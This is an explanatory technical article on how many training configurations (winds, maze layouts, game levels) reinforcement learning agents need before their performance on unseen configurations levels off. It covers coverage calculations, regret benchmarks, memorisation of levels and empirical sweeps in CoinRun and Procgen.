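# How many training configurations a reinforcement learning agent needs to generalise to unseen dynamics and layouts

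## Background: training on some configurations and testing on others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. The agent, now usually a neural network, observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to make the total reward as large as possible. For a long time most researchers tested an agent in the same environment they had trained it in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect evidence that such agents often fail after slight changes to the environment, sometimes after only a new random seed for the starting position.

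The usual remedy is to train on many variants of the environment and test on others. Test scores tend to rise quickly over the first variants and then level off. The point where they level off matters in practice because each further variant takes design work or computing time.

### The contextual MDP

A single environment is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs that share the same states and actions, while an extra variable, the context, determines the dynamics, rewards and starting states. A configuration is one value of the context, such as a maze layout, friction coefficient or wind direction.

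*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated task called AntWind, in which a four-legged robot has to walk forward as fast as it can while wind pushes it from a direction it cannot see. Training uses 16 wind directions and testing uses four others. The robot's body and possible movements stay the same, but the wind changes where a given push of the legs carries it, so each wind direction is a separate MDP. Each maze layout is also a separate MDP, since a wall changes where a step forward leads. Kirk and colleagues mostly classify layouts as variation in the starting state instead, so the same maze can appear in the literature as a change in either dynamics or starting state.

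The definition requires the context to stay constant within an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. For example, the wind can change between walks but not during one. Biedenkapp (2026) objects in *Contextual Intelligence* that real environments often break this rule, for instance when a robot's battery runs down as it moves. Most experiments and theorems on the number of training configurations assume a constant context anyway.

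Whether the agent can observe the configuration is a separate choice. With a sensor for wind direction, the problem is an ordinary MDP with a larger state. Without one, the agent has to act without knowing the wind direction or infer it from how its body moves. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that earlier comparisons found that direct access to the configuration does not always help.

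### Configurations, experience and simulator copies

Papers on this subject report several large numbers that are easy to mix up. For a robot learning to walk in different winds, the number of distinct training configurations, N, is the number of winds. The amount of experience in each configuration is the number of steps the robot has walked in each wind. The number of parallel simulator copies is the number of robots the computer simulates at once, and some papers also call this N.

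Experiments often tie the number of training levels to the number of steps spent on each. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a platform game, CoinRun, for 256 million steps regardless of the number of levels. With 100 levels, that leaves about 2.6 million steps per level, and with 16,000 levels it leaves 16,000 steps per level. A curve of performance against the number of levels therefore mixes two effects, since the agent meets more variety but practises less on each level. Holding the steps per level constant would make the total grow with the number of levels, and could give a different curve for the same game.

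Training uses parallel copies to gather data. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, every copy runs the current policy for some number of steps, and the algorithm then updates the policy on the pooled data. The amount of data per update is the number of copies times the number of steps per copy. With 16 winds and 4,096 copies, about 256 robots walk in each wind at once. Doubling the copies gives each update more data to average over, but the policy still trains on only 16 winds.

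This matters because too few copies can also cause a plateau. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on a fixed set of 512 simulated robot bodies and varied, among other things, how much data went into each update. Small batches combined with large policy changes left the agent stuck below the return it could reach, even though the set of bodies stayed the same. In their largest experiment, on a stream of randomly generated physics puzzles, nearly every copy ran a different puzzle, so the number of copies and the variety of configurations rose together. A plateau in return can therefore have several causes, and a reader has to check which numbers the experimenters varied.

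### The standard experiment

Return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. In the standard experiment, researchers train an agent on N configurations, freeze its weights, and measure its average return on those configurations and on a separate set kept for testing. They repeat this with new agents for larger values of N, and plot training return and test return against N.

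Cobbe and colleagues trained eight CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on new levels generated for every episode. They averaged each final score over 10,000 episodes and ran the procedure five times, with new training sets each time. The repetition matters most when the training set is small, because one lucky or unlucky draw of levels can change the result.

Researchers call such tests zero-shot, meaning that the agent's weights do not change after training. The term does not specify what the agent may observe before it acts. The CoinRun agent sees only the game screen. Bobrin and colleagues give their agent a recording of random movement in the new configuration, without rewards, from which it can infer the wind or the walls. Kirk and colleagues allow an agent to adapt within the test episode but exclude any other data from the test configurations, so a test that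 supplies the recording would not count as zero-shot by their definition. Scores from tests with and without such a recording are not directly comparable.

Saturation is the range of N beyond which another configuration adds little test return. The generalisation gap is the training return minus the test return. Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as a supplement to test return, because a policy that acts at random scores equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with computer-generated levels. In some of those games, trained agents also had a small gap only because they did poorly on both the training and test levels.

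A test curve can also be flat while the gap is wide, because saturation describes the slope of the test curve and the gap is its distance from the training curve. Bobrin and colleagues report that test return for their method Belief-FB stopped improving noticeably at about 25 configurations. With 30 training layouts in a maze task, PointMass, the method still scored 0.76 on the training layouts and 0.45 on 20 unseen ones. Their refined version, Rotation-FB, scored 0.88 and 0.55. Its gap was slightly wider, so ranking the methods by gap would favour Belief-FB, even though Rotation-FB did better on the unseen layouts.

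A flat test curve may not be a true plateau if the gap between training and test return is still wide. If training and test configurations come from the same distribution and the network has a fixed size, the two curves should eventually meet as N grows, because a larger training set is harder to memorise. For them to meet, the training return must fall or the test return must start to climb again. A flat stretch between 25 and 50 configurations is not enough to predict which will happen at 5,000.

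### Inside and outside the training range

The difficulty of the test depends on whether its configurations lie inside the range seen in training (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). If the 16 training winds are spread around the whole compass, any new wind direction falls between two of them. If they all come from the north-west quarter, testing on a southerly wind is extrapolation, and would still be after adding another hundred north-westerly winds to the training set.

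When several factors vary, there is a case between interpolation and extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing it with both at 0.5 combines values that it has only seen separately, which they call combinatorial interpolation. Testing it with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation.

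Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this distinction into a benchmark of six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Each task has three versions, with parameters fixed at default values, drawn at random from ranges around the defaults, or taken from extremes outside those ranges. The ranges represent conditions in which one could sensibly collect training data, and the extremes represent rare cases that arise after deployment.

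Generated game levels do not fit this scheme well. Each level comes from a random seed, and seed 301 does not lie between seeds 300 and 302 in any useful sense. Kirk and colleagues point out that experimenters can then vary only the number of training seeds. The test is within-distribution, a term that *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) uses for new data from the same process that produced the training data. For both kinds of environment, coverage means the extent to which the training configurations include, or lie close to, those that can occur in the test.

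### Belief

When the wind is hidden, the robot can still learn about it by walking. The belief is the agent's probability distribution over configurations, given everything it has observed so far. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every configuration c by the probability that c gives to the observed movement, and then rescales the results to sum to one:

new belief in c ∝ old belief in c × probability of the observed next state under c

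Suppose the wind is equally likely to come from the left or the right, and the robot drifts to the right, which has probability 0.9 under a left wind and 0.1 under a right wind. The robot's belief in a left wind rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second such drift raises it to about 0.99. Few practical systems carry out this calculation exactly. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to compress the history into an approximate belief, and Bobrin and colleagues use a transformer for a similar purpose.

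An agent can also be uncertain about a configuration it observes fully, because it has trained on too few others. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a map, which identifies the right enclosure unambiguously, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map always works in the training zoos, so ordinary training teaches the robot to read maps. If it has trained in too few zoos to read at least 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to peek.

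### Regret and its benchmarks

Regret is how much less return a policy earns than a benchmark policy. Its size depends heavily on the benchmark, as a small example shows. The wind now comes from the left in 70% of episodes and from the right in 30%. An episode has ten rounds, and in each round the robot leans left or right. If it leans into the wind, it stays upright and earns one point. Otherwise it falls over and earns nothing. Every round starts from the same position, so the robot cannot tell the wind's direction from the current state.

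| Policy | Left wind | Right wind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lean left | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Always lean right | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Lean left, switch for good after a fall | 10 | 9 | 9.7 |
| Know the wind in advance | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The instance-optimal benchmark is the best policy for the particular configuration, and it scores 10 in either wind. The average-optimal benchmark is the best single policy on average over configurations. It is usually restricted to choosing actions from the current state alone, in which case it always leans left and scores 7 on average. The Bayes-optimal benchmark is the best policy that can use its own history, given the 70/30 distribution of winds. It scores 9.7 on average because it loses at most one round identifying the wind.

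A robot that always leans left therefore has a regret of 3 against the instance-optimal benchmark, 2.7 against the Bayes-optimal one and zero against the average-optimal one. Its generalisation gap is also about zero if the training winds came in the same proportions. The robot would need memory to do better. More training configurations would only improve its estimate of the 70/30 split, which it already acts on correctly, and it would still fall over in every right wind.

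Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*. They constructed families of MDPs with opposed best actions, in which every policy deployed without further learning falls short of the instance-optimal return by at least a fixed amount on average. In some of these families, the loss is at least half of the largest possible return. If the two winds in the example were equally likely, a robot without memory would lose exactly half.

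The Bayes-optimal policy can never beat the instance-optimal one on average, because it has to find out which configuration it is in, while the instance-optimal policy is given that information. The difference can be small. In an example from Zintgraf and colleagues, an agent must find a hidden goal in a grid. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically, and from the second episode on it does as well as an agent that was given the goal's location from the start. Researchers can compute the Bayes-optimal policy exactly only in very small problems, so in larger ones they use it mainly as a target for approximation.

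Results on sample size and regret differ in which of these benchmarks they use. Bobrin and colleagues measure regret against the instance-optimal policy, while Ye and colleagues guarantee near-optimal average return when the agent cannot learn during the test. An agent with near-optimal average return in this setting can still have high regret against the instance-optimal policy.

Reported values of N differ just as widely. Belief-FB's test performance levelled off at about 25 configurations, whereas agents in Procgen needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. These figures differ partly because they measure different things, since test performance can level off long before the gap closes. The tasks, agents and training budgets also differ. The practical question is at what N test performance levels off for a given problem, and which of these factors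 determines that N.

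## Why small training sets fail and why gains shrink as coverage grows

An agent trained on only a few configurations can earn a high return by recognising each one and repeating the actions that worked there, but this fails in configurations it hasn't trained on. A larger training set makes this strategy harder and makes a new configuration more likely to resemble one the agent has trained on. The growing resemblance is enough to make performance on new configurations rise steeply and then flatten as the training set grows, and in simple cases one can calculate that curve exactly.

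### Recognising a level and replaying the solution

*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that moves through a grid maze and sees only the squares next to it. In every maze a trail of blue tiles leads to the goal, but one training maze also has a shortcut. Each training maze has a different opening view, so the agent can tell from its first observation which maze it is in. It learns to take the shortcut in the maze that has one. If a new maze has the same opening view as that maze, the agent follows the remembered route and misses the goal, which it would have reached by following the blue tiles.

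The same researchers tested whether agents in Procgen games store this kind of information. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels per game, then trained a linear classifier to identify the current level from the activations inside the agent's network. It was right 49% of the time, against 0.5% for a random guess. Across games and training methods, agents whose networks held more information about the level also had wider generalisation gaps, with a correlation of 0.6. When training favoured levels that were hard to identify, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19% and the gap shrank more than under any other method, but test scores were the worst.

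PPO encourages an agent to recognise levels even when this does not help it act. The agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. The return depends on details of the level, such as how far away the goal is, so a critic that recognises the level makes better predictions. The actor and critic often share most of one network, so the actor can use the same information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) tested separate networks for the two. In Procgen, the actor's network then held 20% less information about the level than the shared network, and the critic's held 35% more.

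Even an ideal actor's behaviour would reveal something about the level. In an example from the 2025 paper, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line, and the share of defective parts varies between levels. An agent that rejects parts correctly will reject more on some levels than on others. So a classifier that identifies the level better than chance does not by itself prove overfitting. The harmful case is a rule such as "three parts on the line means level 1, and in level 1 the triangle is defective".

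### Reusing levels changes which policy is best

Replaying solutions is the correct response to the problem a small training set poses. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) defines an instance as a level in which all random events are fixed in advance, so the same sequence of actions always has the same result. To illustrate the effect of reusing instances, the paper describes ten slot machines, one of which pays out on 60% of pulls and the other nine on 40%. The best general policy is to keep pulling the 60% machine.

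Suppose an agent trains on a single session in which every machine's payout at every pull is fixed in advance. At any given pull, the chance that at least one of the ten machines pays is 99.6%, so an agent that memorises the session can win almost every time. In a new session it wins about 43% of the time, because the machines it has learned to pull are mostly ones that pay 40% of the time. Memorising the session beats the general policy in training but does not transfer, because the best action in training depends on the whole history of the session, while in the real game it is always the same.

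With 1,000 recorded sessions, the agent first has to work out which one it is in. Each pull reveals only a win or a loss, so this takes at least ten pulls, and the agent also has to store 1,000 different solutions. Bertran and colleagues show that as instances accumulate, the dynamics the agent experiences approach the true ones. They also prove a bound on the average generalisation gap:

average gap ≤ C × √(2I / N)

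C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible return, and I is the mutual information between the training set and the learned policy, which measures how much information the policy contains about its training levels. Adding levels does not automatically shrink this bound. If the policy is a lookup table with one stored solution per level, I grows in proportion to N and the bound stays the same. The bound shrinks only when the policy retains less information about each level, as happens when a network of fixed size has to fit more levels.

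Bertran and colleagues trained a specialised agent on 500 levels of the game CoinRun and a general agent on an unlimited supply. Agents earn 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. The specialised agent scored 9.74 on its 500 training levels and 7.47 on new ones, while the general agent scored 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. As the theory predicts, the general agent did worse on the 500 levels. It also took about five frames longer on average to reach the coin on those levels, in episodes of 45 to 50 frames, although the difference varied a lot between levels. The specialised agent could jump without checking the landing spot because it had seen that spot before.

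Changing the training method can discourage such tricks without adding levels. The same study split the 500 levels into ten groups, trained a policy on each, and played with the average of the ten policies. An action that works only on one remembered level then gets little weight from the other nine policies. The test score rose to 8.23, which closed about half the gap to the agent with unlimited levels. The test score at a given N therefore depends on the training method as well as on coverage.

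### Uncertainty about unseen configurations

Memorisation is not the only reason agents fail with few configurations. In the zookeeper example from the previous section, the robot can see the whole map but has trained on too few maps to read a new one reliably. Many possible rules for linking maps to enclosures fit the training zoos equally well, and the robot does not know which of them holds in the new zoo. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here, the hidden part is which rules link maps to enclosures.

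They call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, one environment is drawn from all those consistent with the training data, weighted by how probable each one is, and the agent is not told which. If the agent's prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time. The best policy can include actions that are not optimal in any single environment. Peeking through the windows is one such action, since reading the map correctly is better in every zoo.

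Ghosh and colleagues used a guessing game to show how ignoring this uncertainty hurts performance. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. Standard training produces an agent that always gives the same answer for the same picture, because each training picture always has the same correct answer. If its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it repeats that guess until time runs out.

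Suppose an agent's first choice is right for 90% of new pictures, its second choice is right for the rest, and an episode allows 20 guesses. An agent that repeats its first choice loses 2 points on average, while one that moves to its second choice after a failure loses only 0.1. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, giving its first choice 75% of the time and its second 25%, and loses about 0.6. All three agents have the same knowledge and would score the same on the training pictures.

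When standard PPO was trained on only 50 levels of the Procgen maze game, its test return fell during training and ended below that of the initial random policy. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this fall by training four policies on overlapping subsets of the levels and penalising disagreement between them.

### Counting layouts the agent has not seen

The shape of the curve is easiest to derive when there is a fixed list of possible configurations. Suppose a warehouse has M = 20 equally likely layouts and each training configuration is a random draw from them, so repeats can occur. One draw misses a particular layout with probability 1 − 1/20. All N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/20)^N, and since this holds for every layout, it is also the expected share of layouts that the agent has not seen:

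expected unseen share = (1 − 1/M)^N

The last column of the table assumes that the agent scores 100 on layouts it has seen and 40 on the others.

| Draws (N) | Unseen share | Reduction from one more draw | Average test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5 points | 40 |
| 20 | 36% | 1.8 points | 78.5 |
| 60 | 4.6% | 0.23 points | 97.2 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.03 points | 99.6 |

Another random draw helps only if it adds a missing layout, which becomes less likely as fewer layouts are missing. The curve therefore flattens even if the agent learns each layout perfectly. Random sampling also produces many repeats, which a designer who can list all 20 layouts can avoid by including each one once.

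This calculation cannot explain the curves for games with generated levels. If a game can produce a billion levels, 10,000 random draws leave 99.999% of them unseen. Test return improves in these games only because the agent learns what levels have in common, such as the need to jump over pits.

### Rare configurations

Real configurations are rarely equally likely. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) uses 400 small grid worlds whose frequencies follow a power law (a Zipfian distribution). The probability of the xth most common world is proportional to 1/x^θ, so a larger θ makes the distribution more uneven. With θ = 1, the most common world makes up 15% of episodes and the rarest 0.04%. The next table shows the chance that a test episode takes place in a world missing from the training set, both for this distribution and for 400 equally likely worlds.

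| Draws (N) | Equally likely worlds | Power law, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 41% |
| 400 | 37% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 4,000 | under 0.01% | 1.5% |

Under the power law, progress is faster at first, because a few draws cover the common worlds, and much slower later. The curve can look flat while many rare worlds have not yet been drawn.

Average test return can hide failures in rare situations. In the example with θ = 1, an agent that fails in all 80 of the rarest worlds loses only 3.4% of its average score. *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Chan et al., 2022) therefore also measures success separately on the rarest 20% of training situations, giving each the same weight. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (2025) adds a new long-tailed 3D environment. Garcin and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 448 maze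 layouts of a type that almost never appeared among their 512 training layouts. When they added layouts from a generative model fitted to the training set, agents solved about twice as many of these rare mazes as with the next best method.

### Distance to the nearest training configuration

For a continuous factor such as wind direction, the chance of meeting exactly the same configuration twice is zero, and what matters is how close the nearest training configuration is. Treat the compass as a circle with a circumference of 1, and draw N training directions at random. The nearest one is more than a distance r from a test direction only if all N fall outside an arc of length 2r around it, which has probability (1 − 2r)^N. Adding up this probability over all distances from 0 to 1/2 gives the average distance:

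expected distance to the nearest training direction = 1 / (2(N + 1))

The average distance to the nearest training direction is 0.1 of the circle (36°) for 4 directions, 0.02 (7.2°) for 24 and 0.01 (3.6°) for 49. Spacing N directions evenly would roughly halve this distance, to 1/(4N) of the circle.

Estimating lost return from distance requires assuming how quickly performance declines. Suppose a robot earns 100 points in a wind it has trained in, and loses one point for every hundredth of the circle between the test wind and the nearest training wind. Its average test return is then 90 with 4 training winds, 98 with 24 and 99 with 49. Going from 24 to 49 winds adds one point, which normal variation between training runs could easily hide.

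Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, assume a straight-line loss of this kind to decide which configurations to train on. They based this assumption on CartPole, a pole-balancing task where return fell as the test configuration moved away from the training one, though they acknowledge that the measured curves do not look strictly linear.

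There is also a theorem behind the assumption. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, call a contextual MDP smooth if a small change in the configuration causes at most a proportionally small change in the rewards and transition probabilities. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, calculate what this implies for a fixed policy. Its return in two configurations differs by at most their distance multiplied by

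L_r / (1 − γ) + γ L_p R_max / (1 − γ)²

L_r and L_p are the largest rates at which rewards and transition probabilities change with the configuration, R_max is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less each later reward counts. The number of steps that matter is roughly 1/(1 − γ). This number is squared in the second term because a small error can occur at each of those steps and affect all later rewards.

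The theorem gives the shape of the curve but only a loose limit on its height. With γ = 0.99, L_p = 1 and rewards between 0 and R_max that do not depend on the wind, the bound allows a loss of 99% of the largest possible return at a distance of 0.01, the average for 49 random winds. Actual losses can be far smaller, because the bound must hold for the worst problem that satisfies the assumptions.

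Good generalisation does not require smoothness either. If two buildings differ only in a room that the robot never enters, even a large difference has no effect on its return. Cho and colleagues (2026) also found that distance is an unreliable guide to lost return, which can depend strongly on one factor and hardly at all on another. They trained controllers for CartPole with varying pole length and cart mass, and asked how many were needed to keep the loss below a tolerance across 400 configurations. They needed 229 controllers when they relied on distance and an estimated rate of loss, but only 31 when they measured the loss directly at every configuration. For a weight on a spring with varying stiffness and damping, the numbers were 139 and 4. In CartPole, a controller often still worked after a large change in cart mass, so a circle drawn around its training configuration left out many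 of the configurations it could handle.

### Several factors at once

Coverage becomes much harder when several factors vary independently. With d factors, a ball of radius r around each training configuration has a volume proportional to r^d, so N balls can fill the space only if N × r^d is at least some constant. The typical distance from an unseen configuration to the nearest training configuration therefore falls as N^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes twice as many configurations with one factor, 32 times as many with five, and 1,024 times as many with ten.

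If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a grid with five evenly spaced values per factor puts every possible value within 0.1 of a training value. Such a grid needs 5 configurations for one factor, 25 for two, 3,125 for five, and almost 10 million for ten. Only factors that affect the return count towards d, so if eight of ten varying factors make little difference, the problem is closer to two-dimensional.

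Smoothness alone does not prevent this growth. Modi and colleagues prove this by spreading many separate learning problems across the space of configurations. Each problem has its own best actions, and the differences between actions fade with distance, so the family is still smooth. Learning to solve one problem does not help the agent with the others, so the number of poor episodes before it succeeds everywhere grows at least in proportion to the number of balls needed to cover the space. Their agent sees the configuration and keeps learning, so the difficulty does not come from hidden information.

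In the same paper, Modi and colleagues also consider a stronger assumption, that each configuration's dynamics are a weighted mixture of a few unknown base MDPs and the weights are known. Experience in any configuration then improves the estimates of the same base MDPs, so the agent no longer needs a separate sample from every region.

Another approach uses known physics to create training data for new configurations. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, assume that the agent can observe the configuration and knows how the next state would change if the configuration changed slightly. If turning the wind by one degree would have moved the robot 2 mm further left, the algorithm can shift the end point of a recorded step by 2 mm and use the result as training data for the new wind. They prove that,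 with this method, the error in a given policy's predicted returns grows with the square of the distance from the training configuration, provided the dynamics and rewards are smooth enough and the discount factor is not too close to 1.

Their theorem concerns a single training configuration. If the same result held around each of N configurations, the loss would fall as N^(−2/d) instead of N^(−1/d). With ten factors, halving the loss would then take 32 times as many configurations instead of 1,024. The number needed would still grow exponentially in d, but with half the exponent.

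### Where the calculation breaks down

The distance argument fails when a small change in the configuration has a large effect. For example, a robot in a maze with a sliding door might fit through only if the door is less than half closed. If it trains with the door 49% closed, it learns a route that is blocked when the door is 51% closed. With N training mazes and random door positions, about 1/(2N) of test mazes have their nearest training maze on the other side of the threshold, so average return still improves with N. The worst case does not improve, because the robot can still lose all its return in a maze just beyond the threshold.

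With several doors, the number of layouts becomes a problem again. Ten doors that can each be open or closed make 1,024 layouts, and if all are equally likely, 1,024 random draws will miss about 37% of them on average. An agent that learns to check each door and turn back if it is closed could manage with far fewer draws, since it does not need to have seen every combination.

That depends on the agent learning a rule that works between training configurations, which neural networks do not always do. An agent that has memorised its training winds can fail in a wind between two of them, even when both are close. In a 2022 thesis, Lyle found that deep reinforcement learning agents are prone to memorisation because the values they learn to predict early in training have little structure. Networks first trained to fit rapidly varying functions also interpolated badly when later trained on a different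 target. One remedy in the thesis is distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the trained one without going through that early phase.

When a test value lies outside the training range, adding configurations from that range cannot bring the nearest one closer than its edge. For example, if N training friction values are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1 and the test value is 0.2, the expected distance to the nearest training value is 0.3 + 0.5/(N + 1). This is 0.4 with 4 training values and 0.31 with 49, and it approaches 0.3 as N grows.

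## How many layouts agents needed in games, mazes and navigation

Researchers have varied the number of training layouts in platform games, mazes, dungeons and robot obstacle courses. Test scores stopped improving at about 1,000 layouts in some of these tasks and were still rising at 400,000 in others. The most detailed figures come from CoinRun and two games that its designers built alongside it.

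### CoinRun

Each CoinRun level is a side-scrolling course with a single coin at the far right. The level generator varies the platforms, crates, enemies and pits, and picks one of three difficulty settings. Agents are rewarded only for collecting the coin, so an agent's score is the percentage of levels it solves. Cobbe and colleagues ran their sweep twice, once with a small three-layer image-processing network and once with a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN.

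| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

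With the deeper network, going from 2,000 to 4,000 levels added 5 points to the test score. Doubling to 8,000 levels added 1.4 points, and doubling again to 16,000 added 0.5. By then the agent was solving almost every new level, so there was little left to gain. The small network was still improving at 16,000 levels. The gap between its training and test scores narrowed partly because its training score fell by ten points as the training set grew.

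CoinRun success rates overstate how much agents learn from few training levels. *Rogue-Gym* (Kanagawa and Kaneko, 2019) reports that an agent choosing at random between running right and jumping right completes about 62% of the levels. Agents trained on 100 levels therefore learned little more than to move right.

Changes to training can also raise the test score without adding levels. On a fixed set of 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues tried four standard methods for reducing overfitting, including a penalty on large weights and random masking of parts of the image. All four helped, but combining three of them was only slightly better than the best one alone. Making the agent's behaviour more random during training helped more, though those agents also trained for twice as many steps as most of the others.

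### Mazes and larger platform levels

In the second game, RandomMazes, the agent has to find the exit of a maze between 3 and 25 squares wide, and sees only the 9 × 9 patch around it. With 1,000 training mazes it solved 68% of new ones. Each doubling of the number of training mazes then added about 4 to 6 points, up to 98% with 64,000 mazes. The next doubling added 1.4 points, and the one after that almost nothing.

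CoinRun's curve has a similar shape, but the last doubling to add around 5 points ended at 4,000 levels, compared with about 16 times as many in the mazes. Each doubling requires twice as many new mazes as the last, so steady gains per doubling look like a steep rise followed by a long flattening on a linear axis. The first 1,000 extra mazes added 6 points, whereas 32,000 extra mazes near the end of the climb added 4.6.

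The third game, CoinRun-Platforms, has larger levels with several coins and moving monsters, and a bonus for collecting all the coins. Agents trained for 2 billion steps on sets of 100 to 409,600 levels. With 25,600 levels, they scored 12.2 on both training and new levels, so the gap had closed. The test score still rose to 13.8 with 102,400 levels and 15.2 with 409,600, which shows that adding levels can improve performance even after the gap closes.

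The training score in this game fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. This may be because the agent could memorise 100 levels but not 1,600, and learned to play well in general only from much larger sets. The agents had also not finished learning. With unlimited levels, the score was 15.9 after 2 billion steps but levelled off at about 20 after roughly 6 billion. The generalisation gap had already closed at 25,600 levels, so the gains from adding more levels came from learning the game better within the same number of steps.

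### Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues next ran the sweep on all 16 Procgen games. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with four runs per setting, and tested them on the full range of levels. Each run takes about 24 hours on one GPU, so each training-set size takes roughly 1,500 GPU-hours across the 16 games. That may be why few researchers have repeated the experiment.

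Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, the training return also rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the dataset grows, because a larger dataset is harder to fit.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. The generator produces both easy and hard levels. In a hard level, an agent that acts almost at random may never reach the reward, so it has nothing to learn from. In an easy level, it reaches the reward by luck and learns, for example, to jump over a pit. With that skill, it can reach the end of harder levels. A large training set contains more levels of every difficulty, so the agent has more intermediate levels to learn from between the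 easy and the hard ones.

In one experiment, PPO agents were each trained on a single hand-picked hard level, in eight different games. After 200 million steps, the average return was zero in all eight. This shows that an agent can fail for lack of easier levels, although a hand-picked hard level is a more extreme case than a random set of 100 levels.

Another experiment removed variety by fixing the order of the levels. The agent always started on the same first level, moved on to the same second level if it succeeded, and started again if it failed, similar to the usual way of training on Atari games. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers tested the agents on levels in random order, the scores showed that they had learned almost nothing that carried over.

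Doubling or quadrupling the number of channels in each layer of IMPALA-CNN, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 or 16, also improved learning speed and test scores for agents trained on 500 levels. The small network from the CoinRun study almost completely failed to learn.

### What a score on 200 levels measures

Because the full sweep takes so much computing power, Cobbe and colleagues recommended training on 500 levels per game, or 200 in an easier version that needs about an eighth of the computing power. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalise near that number, which makes differences between methods visible, and did not mean it to be sufficient. The convention has lasted, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the first 200 easy levels for training. Most published Procgen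 results therefore compare methods at one point on the steep part of the curve and do not show where it flattens.

Some of these scores are no better than chance. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared PPO agents trained on 200 levels in eight of the games with an agent that picks actions at random. In Heist, where the player collects keys to open locks in a maze, the trained agents scored 2.9 on new levels and the random agent scored 3.2, a difference within the noise. Longer training raised the trained agents' score on the training levels to 6.9, about twice the random agent's 3.5, but did not change their score on new levels. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) also ranks Heist and Procgen's maze game as the hardest in the suite for generalisation. A flat curve in such a game can mean that the agent has not begun to generalise.

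Test results also depend on how the agent picks its actions. A trained policy assigns a probability to each action, and the experimenter can either sample an action from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari's agents scored 5.9 on new levels when sampling and 0.6 when always taking the most probable action, while random play scored 1.2. Two sweeps that pick actions differently could therefore produce very different curves from the same agents.

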